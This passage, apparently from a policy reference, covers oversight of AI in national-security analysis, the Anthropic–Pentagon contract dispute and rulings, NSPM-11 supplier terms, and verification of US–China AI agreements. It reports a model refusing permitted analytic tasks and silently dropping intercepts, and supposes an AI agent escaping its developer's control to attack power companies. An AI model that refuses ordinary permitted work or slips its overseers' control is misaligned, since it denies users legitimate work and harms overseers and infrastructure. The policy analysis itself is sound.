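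The whole procedure might take days, but a minister in a crisis may need an answer within an hour. In that case, the agency could keep the source check, the second analyst and the automatic log, mark the report as provisional, and complete the other steps afterwards.

### Oversight in secret

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes two black boxes that make such work difficult to oversee. The first is secrecy, which hides an agency's decisions from the public. The second is the model, whose workings are obscure even to people cleared to use it. A senator who is allowed to read the blockade assessment may still be unable to find out why the model discounted a particular intercept. Deeks worries that officials and their overseers may then be unable to tell whether a decision was lawful, competent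 and justified.

Deeks has proposed that Congress regulate the riskiest national security AI the way it regulates covert action, which requires written approval from the president and notice to the intelligence committees. This process would suit a decision to let a system send assessments to leaders without human review, but it would be far too slow for individual assessments, which agencies produce constantly.

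| Overseer | What it can examine | What it can do | Main limit for AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The agency's files, logs and staff | Audit, investigate and report to the agency head and Congress | Cannot order changes, and the president can dismiss the inspector |
| Legislative committee | Briefings, and documents it requests | Hold hearings, change the law and set budgets | Depends on what the executive discloses |
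| Court | Evidence in a particular case | Issue binding orders | Needs a case brought by someone with a legal injury |

Inspectors general are best placed to check the procedure because they work inside the agency. They could rerun old prompts, read discarded drafts and check whether anyone planted errors. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Defense Department's.

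Congress's intelligence committees have more power but see less, although American law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". A few staff members cannot review thousands of logs. A committee investigating a bad assessment would also want the developer's test results. Under an order of 20 November 2026, summarised by Crowell & Moring, federal contractors must immediately tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their executive-branch work and follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The order will make it harder for Congress to take a larger part in governing national security AI, as Nguyen and Horowitz both want it to.

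Courts can do least about strategic analysis. NSPM-11 expressly creates no right enforceable against the government. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. If a model's error led an agency to put someone on a watch list, that person might have a case, but nobody could sue over a model's overestimate of the risk of a blockade.

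Oversight within the executive has become more concentrated. DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. Clayton is legally responsible for the agencies' AI standards and now also leads the administration's wider technology policy, so he could face pressure to put fast adoption ahead of careful testing.

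The 2024 framework's annual count of waivers would have given the public a limited way to check on the agencies. A more useful report would give the share of assessments that used a model, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the accuracy of forecasts made with and without a model. Agencies could publish these figures after a one-year delay without revealing a source or the subject of any assessment.

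## Conditions that developers set on intelligence customers

A company that sells a model to an intelligence agency can set conditions on its use. Unlike the inspectors general, congressional committees and courts that oversee the agency's analysts, the company is not part of the state. The agency, or the contractor that runs its software, accepts the developer's usage policy as part of the contract. If the agency uses the model for something the policy forbids, it breaks the contract, even if the use is legal. The developer can then object, end the contract or decline to supply the next model.

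These remedies do little if the developer never learns of the breach. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, its model for national security customers, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was running. A safeguard scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if someone inside the agency or its contractor reported it.

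### Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence

In 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its general usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions let these agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) keeps the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

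Anthropic weighs five considerations before it grants an exception:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- what the law authorises the agency to do
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how far independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency and its use of AI

The last factor could exclude a secret service that answers only to a ruling party, even if its request is harmless. The third factor depends more on the agency's relationship with the company than on any protection for the public. Anthropic has published no weights or pass mark for the five factors, so an agency cannot predict the result and outsiders cannot check it.

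The published page is also a poor guide to what Anthropic has agreed in its contracts. It limits the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's risk policy, although Anthropic has placed its strongest models above that tier since 2025. According to the California court, by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which the public learned because the company and the government went to court.

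### Terms that other developers have accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, largely by citing laws and Pentagon policies that already applied. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters. It later added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further contract change. The wider agreements of May 2026 may have replaced these terms.

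OpenAI's written limits were weaker than Anthropic's because they depended on the law staying as it was, but its filters gave it a technical way to enforce them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained, but OpenAI had just won the work that Anthropic had lost.

Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, and does not appear to have published the terms of its classified contract. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, count eight companies with classified contracts by 1 May 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so these companies presumably accepted that wording.

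Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models forbade military and espionage uses until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Chinese military researchers had no such exception, but they were able to adapt Llama that year because they already had the weights.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time without treating them as a security risk. It began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. That autumn, during talks about the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of them except its bans on mass surveillance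 of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

Neither restriction concerned the analysis of foreign states. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy location records on millions of people, but until recently it could not have afforded enough analysts to read them all.

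Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, objected to more than the wording of the restrictions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction, which would be unworkable in combat. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

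On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

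### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because different courts review decisions under the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
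| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

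The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good. But MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he found it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training.

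Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts because the words before it refer to sabotage and malicious functions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

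The statutes' wording explains why the designations fared differently in court, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after years of such criticism. Lin's finding better fits the Pentagon's risk memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The contract dispute was also real, but the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic over it without any designation.

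Lin's injunction still blocks the president's government-wide ban and the designation under § 3252. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling affects the DIA and the NSA but not the CIA. It also applies to far more than the two disputed uses, because the court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system. A DIA analyst could therefore lose the use of Claude for assessing foreign navies because of a disagreement about domestic surveillance.

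It is unclear how fully the Pentagon has carried this out. By 19 October, it had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. His answer, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses.

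On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

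### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

In June 2026, while both cases were under way, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security set terms for every supplier. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system their staff depend on. A company may materially change the system only with the government's knowledge and approval. The White House fact sheet describes a looser rule that would also let a company disable or degrade a system with prior approval.

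The difference matters for hosted models because a developer can always switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Under the memorandum's wording, an agency might therefore have to install the model on machines it controls. Under the fact sheet's version, the developer's promise not to switch the model off without permission might be enough. Unlike Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's cloud filters can stop a task, which makes them harder to reconcile with the memorandum.

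As far as the law permits, officials must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work those companies do as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the demand as a ban on "kill switches", punishable by loss of the contract.

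The memorandum does not require suppliers to accept all lawful uses, and it does not mention models that refuse tasks. Officials could still argue that a supplier that repeatedly insists on restrictions obstructs the policy of making the best models widely available. A company cannot tell from the text how many disputes would count as a pattern.

### When the model itself refuses

Even if a contract permits an agency to use a model for all lawful purposes, the model may refuse a request because its training determines what it will do.

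| Arrangement | What happens after a refusal | Who can change the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial model | The agency asks the developer for different settings or another model | The developer |
| Model adapted for government, on an isolated network | The analyst rewords the request or uses another model until a new version arrives | The developer, by training a replacement that the agency tests |
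| Hosted model with the developer's filters | The agency asks the developer to adjust the filter | The developer, at once for a filter but not for trained refusals |
| "All lawful uses" contract | The agency can treat the refusal as a fault, depending on the contract | Whoever controls the weights |
| NSPM-11 | The agency can seek a fix and must approve any material change | The developer, with approval, or the agency if it has the weights and the right to change them |
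| Designation under § 4713 | The Pentagon can cite the refusal as evidence for excluding the supplier | Nobody, because the Pentagon removes the model |
| Open weights | The agency retrains the model itself | The agency |

The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin treated the refusals as a setting that needed correcting, while the D.C. Circuit counted them as evidence of risk. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude also refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepts that described violence. PJ Media is a partisan outlet that names the wrong judge as the majority's author, so its account needs checking against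 the full record.

If it is right, those refusals would matter more to analysts than either of Anthropic's two restrictions. If a model refuses to process 0.5% of a file of 10,000 intercepts, the analyst loses 50 of them, and if it refuses because they describe violence, those 50 may be the best evidence of a coming attack. An analyst who sees a refusal can read the intercept or try another model, but a summary that omits the 50 without saying so looks complete. Before relying on a model, an agency should test it on old files that contain violent material and count what it leaves out.

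### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. When the D.C. Circuit first declined to pause the designation in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Voters can remove a president and Congress can change a law, but neither chooses a company's directors. An agency that uses models from four suppliers might also have to follow four private policies, any of which could change at the next contract renewal.

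This argument is stronger against some conditions than others. A developer knows more than its customers about where its model fails, so Anthropic's judgement that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets deserves the same weight as a manufacturer's safety warning. But a developer has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic based its restriction on weapons mainly on reliability, and its restriction on surveillance partly on reliability and partly on a political judgement.

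The case for letting suppliers keep such conditions is that a supplier can refuse a use in advance, when other checks may be missing. Congress has not written rules for everything that AI makes possible, and the *Clapper* ruling shows how hard it is to challenge secret surveillance in court.

Competition among suppliers weakens both arguments. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", so the company's refusal was hardly a veto over the armed forces. It also did little to protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon could turn to a company with fewer conditions. A supplier's terms strongly constrain an agency only when the agency has no good alternative, which is also when the objection to private control is strongest.

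Punishing suppliers for stating conditions can also harm the agencies they supply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk. A developer that fears this designation may not disclose that its model does a task badly, and the agency would then discover the weakness only while using the model.

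Congress should decide the political questions, beginning with mass domestic surveillance, so that the answers do not depend on which company wins a contract. Suppliers should remain free to state conditions before a sale. Agencies should remain free to buy elsewhere, but should not blacklist a supplier for setting them. Once a model is in service, a supplier that suspects a breach of its conditions should be able to report it to the agency's inspector general. The intelligence committees should receive the full usage terms of every contract, and the public should receive a summary of the permitted uses.

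## Agreements between rival states and how to check them

A contract or domestic law can bind one government's agencies, but binding a rival's as well requires an agreement. Each side will then want to check whether the other is complying, which arms control specialists call verification. Verification is easiest when the banned activity is large, slow and hard to mistake for anything else. A big training run meets at least the first two conditions. Using a model for intelligence analysis is harder to verify because it is small in scale, secret, and looks from outside like the work of a bank or a university.

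### What an outsider would have to see

| Promise | What a checker would have to observe | How far outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in intelligence analysis | Every computer analysts could use, and their prompts | Hardly at all |
| No training run above a stated size | Large groups of chips and their work over weeks | Partly, with inspections |
| A ceiling on military computing | Chips on secret networks, and work sent elsewhere | Poorly |
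| No attack warning passed to leaders on a model's word alone | Procedures inside a warning centre | Hardly at all |
| Human control over nuclear use | Who decides, and on what evidence | Hardly at all |
| A hotline and notices of AI incidents | Whether calls get an answer and notices arrive | Easily, except for incidents nobody reports |

A ban on AI in intelligence analysis would be very hard to verify, and each side would have a strong reason to cheat. A state that secretly kept using models would analyze more of the intelligence it collected, and a rival that complied would fall behind. A government that only suspected its rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat too.

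The promise about attack warnings is just as hard to check, but a state benefits from keeping it whatever its rival does. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. A rule against passing on a warning based only on a model's output would keep a person in Petrov's role. The rule should also require evidence from at least one source that the model did not process.

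In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a step that comes after the warning of an attack. A model could combine radar, infrared and intercepted signals to estimate an 85% chance that missiles are on their way. A president who ordered a launch based only on that estimate would still satisfy the Lima statement, because a human would have made the decision. The rule on warnings covers this reliance on the model's estimate.

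### What the United States and China have agreed

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but neither government announced a commitment on military AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that the two sides had discussed AI for the first time under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

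At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence", or SI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", so he is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

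In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They could exchange test methods without showing each other their models.

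The most relevant commitment came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but its wording is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes what Bessent told CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version might cover an intelligence assessment that triggers a military response. The other two would allow a model to write the whole assessment, as long as a person ordered the response.

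China's public language is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could eventually include more precise language. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has yet explained how the military understanding will work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

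In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions neither AI nor verification. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. That dialogue would still be a natural place to negotiate the rule on attack warnings, since all three states run warning systems.

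### Counting chips

None of these commitments provides for inspections, which any limit on computing would need. Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods and estimates how soon each could work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped to draft an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to want verification to succeed, but both papers plainly describe what does not work yet.

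Chip accounting starts with each state declaring its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. Chip factories report new production so that the register stays complete. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and tracking it from owner to owner, with random audits. He argues that the supply chain has few enough companies for this to work. Many steps have only one to three, whereas each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control group, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

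Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in. Checking a chip's location remotely would take longer. The chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. No signal travels faster than light, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 kilometres of it. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips probably need better protection against key extraction.

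The opening inventory would be a serious problem with China, which holds smuggled chips and makes a growing number of its own. If a state declared a million chips but had 5% more, the 50,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 77 days at the sustained speed used earlier in this reference. That is also about 26 times the number of chips needed for 5,000 analysts to each give a model a 50-million-token file every day. An inventory therefore has to be very accurate to rule out a secret training run, and no realistic inventory could rule out secret analysis.

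### Checking what a cluster is running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation. One chip working for an hour performs:

3 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^18 operations

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 93 million chip-hours. A centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for about 89% of them to show that there was no room for such a run. If ten centres of that size could work together, their operators would have to account for 99%. The chip-hours left unexplained would still be more than enough for intelligence analysis.

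Inspectors could test the register by re-running the work listed in a random sample of entries. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would expose at least one about 95% of the time. If only one entry in 10,000 were false, the chance would be about 3%. Hiding a large training run would take many false entries, but an intelligence agency might need only one to hide its work. Re-running also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what they run there, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

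Other checks avoid looking at what the chips are computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with undeclared work, but the auditor does not learn what the work is. Inspectors could also try to recognise training from a data centre's power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a government were determined to disguise it.

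They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. An analyst's 50-million-token file is about 200 megabytes of text, a thousandth of that. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links inside groups of, for example, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. The limit would probably require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but not access to the code.

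Such a limit would, by design, not restrict intelligence analysis, since 128 chips could read the analyst's file in under five minutes. This helps negotiators who want to limit training, because intelligence agencies have less reason to oppose a treaty that does not affect their daily work. However, new methods for training across distant sites could weaken the limit, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient.

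### Tamper-evident hardware

A more ambitious method attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip may contact. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

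With this hardware, an inspector could confirm a simple fact, such as that no large training run took place, without seeing the underlying data. Limits on intelligence analysis would be harder to verify, because a check for whether a chip is running a model would give the same result at a spy agency and a hospital. To tell the two apart, the processor would have to interpret the prompts, and an agency would never let a device approved by its rival read prompts containing intercepted messages.

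Secure hardware could be more useful for testing a model's abilities. Chips that run only code both sides have approved could let one state test another's model without copying its weights. The tested state would also have to prove that the model tested was the one it actually used. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of such hardware soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

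### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal what instruments miss, and Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for reports of secret AI projects, with asylum for the informant's family.

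These methods suit limits on training because inspectors would know whom to ask. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development at perhaps tens of thousands. A large project also needs electricians, accountants and suppliers, any of whom might notice something. A handful of officers with security clearances could run a downloaded model for analysis without such rare skills. An officer who told a foreign inspector about it would probably be prosecuted at home for espionage.

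The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Even if governments were more willing to demand inspections for AI, analysts could shut down a small cluster and erase its logs before the inspectors entered the site.

### Satellites and other national means

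States can also check one another without anyone's help, using their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. The precedent for protecting these is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing things from them. However, neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so work that had always been done under a roof could stay there.

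The protection proved useful in 1983, when American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outwards. The two sides argued for six years, but neither could deny that the radar existed, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

An AI treaty could protect satellites that watch data centres in the same way, and forbid states from camouflaging the centres' power lines and cooling equipment. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. By contrast, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Scher and Thiergart warn that even large secret data centres may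 be hard to find, and would rather track chips than buildings. Scher adds that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A smaller open-weight model fits on eight H100s, so a cluster that analysts use to run one could also go undetected.

### Limits on military systems only

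Negotiators might find a limit on computing easier to accept if it covered only military systems. Companies and universities would be exempt, and inspectors would not enter commercial data centres. Each government controls its armed forces, so it could comply without new laws on private business. It could also present the deal as arms control rather than a restriction on its economy.

The limit would be easier to accept mainly because it would restrict so little. American and Chinese military agencies mostly adapt models that companies have trained, so a ban on large training runs in military data centres would stop almost nothing. A limit on running models would have to be very low to matter. For example, if an agency were limited to 1,000 military chips, they would be enough to process about half the daily reading of 5,000 analysts. The agency could send the rest to a contractor, whose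 chips would be among the hundreds of thousands the treaty exempts.

For general-purpose chips, a military-only limit would also be harder to check than a limit on all large training runs, though easier to agree on. Governments would be least willing to open their military data centres to a rival, and inspectors would have to examine commercial ones anyway to see whether they were doing military work. A military-only limit would make more sense for special equipment with no civilian use, such as a computer built into a missile warning system.

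### Secrets that inspection would expose

An agreement on AI training is supposed to leave each side's intelligence work alone, but inspecting a data centre used for both could expose that work. Inspectors who examine what the centre is running may see which languages an agency translates, how much it reads in a crisis or what it wants to know. They may also learn where the building is vulnerable, and could copy a company's model weights if security is poor.

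Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, without dismantling the missiles. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on connections between chips, because an inspector can check the cables without reading any files. But Fujimoto and Benz stress that no physical measurement reveals whether an AI system will cause harm. Physical measurements also can't distinguish a study of a navy from a study of shipping delays.

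Negotiators can reduce the exposure by choosing what to inspect. They could agree to keep classified networks in separate buildings and allow each side a small, declared number of chips there, which inspectors may count but not examine. A reserve of 2,000 chips would need more than five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so it would pose little risk to a limit on training. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody secretly added chips.

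### Using intelligence to check a limit on intelligence

Analysts must still decide whether a new building in a satellite photograph is a data centre or a warehouse, and whether a company's missing chips are a violation or a clerical error. Scher's list includes intercepted communications, financial records, human sources and published research, which are the usual sources for an intelligence assessment. Agencies would want to use AI for this work because the relevant procurement notices and shipping records run to millions of pages.

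A treaty that banned AI in intelligence analysis would forbid a tool its members needed to enforce it. An exception for verification would solve that problem but undo the ban, because analysts can use the same model to check a rival's power stations for hidden data centres and for signs of mobilisation. The same analysts would probably read both results.

If a model making such an assessment mistakes an aluminium smelter for a training centre and an official publicly accuses the rival, the error creates the kind of dispute the treaty was meant to prevent. Analysts checking a treaty need the same safeguards as those assessing a blockade, especially a second analyst who reaches a view independently. The ABM Treaty also set up a standing commission where the two sides could ask about ambiguous activity in private. An AI agreement needs something similar, and the new US–China dialogue could take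 on that role.

### What unverified promises can do

If nobody can check compliance, a ban on AI analysis is worthless, because each side has a reason to break it. The rule on attack warnings can still be useful, because it works through the officers it binds. Suppose a model in the rival's warning centre reports an incoming attack during a blockade crisis. An officer there with standing orders to find independent evidence may prevent a war, whether or not anyone in the other capital believed the rival's promise to follow the rule.

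Leaders can strengthen such a promise by giving the orders publicly. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. He also suggests that AI developers submit regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Officers from different parts of a warning centre could sign similar statements. A government could still order them to lie, but more people would then know about the lie.

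Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The American and Chinese armed forces already have one, a set of rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the past year's conduct under those rules. A yearly review of AI incidents could work similarly, with each side bringing cases that alarmed it.

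The incident channel is easier to judge because each side finds out whether the other answers. Past experience is mixed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should test the AI channel every month and agree on what counts as an incident. The definition should cover an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks foreign power companies, because analysts in the country under attack could easily mistake this for a state operation. A government might use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so analysts would have to check its explanation against other evidence.

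An unverified promise becomes dangerous if a government relies on it when making its own plans. The government should not reduce its warning forces or keep fewer submarines at sea because a rival has promised to keep humans in control. A minister also should not treat the promise as evidence that a particular order came from a careful human decision. Its more modest use in a crisis is to prompt the minister to ask over the hotline whether a person has confirmed the warning, and to give the official who answers a reason to find out.
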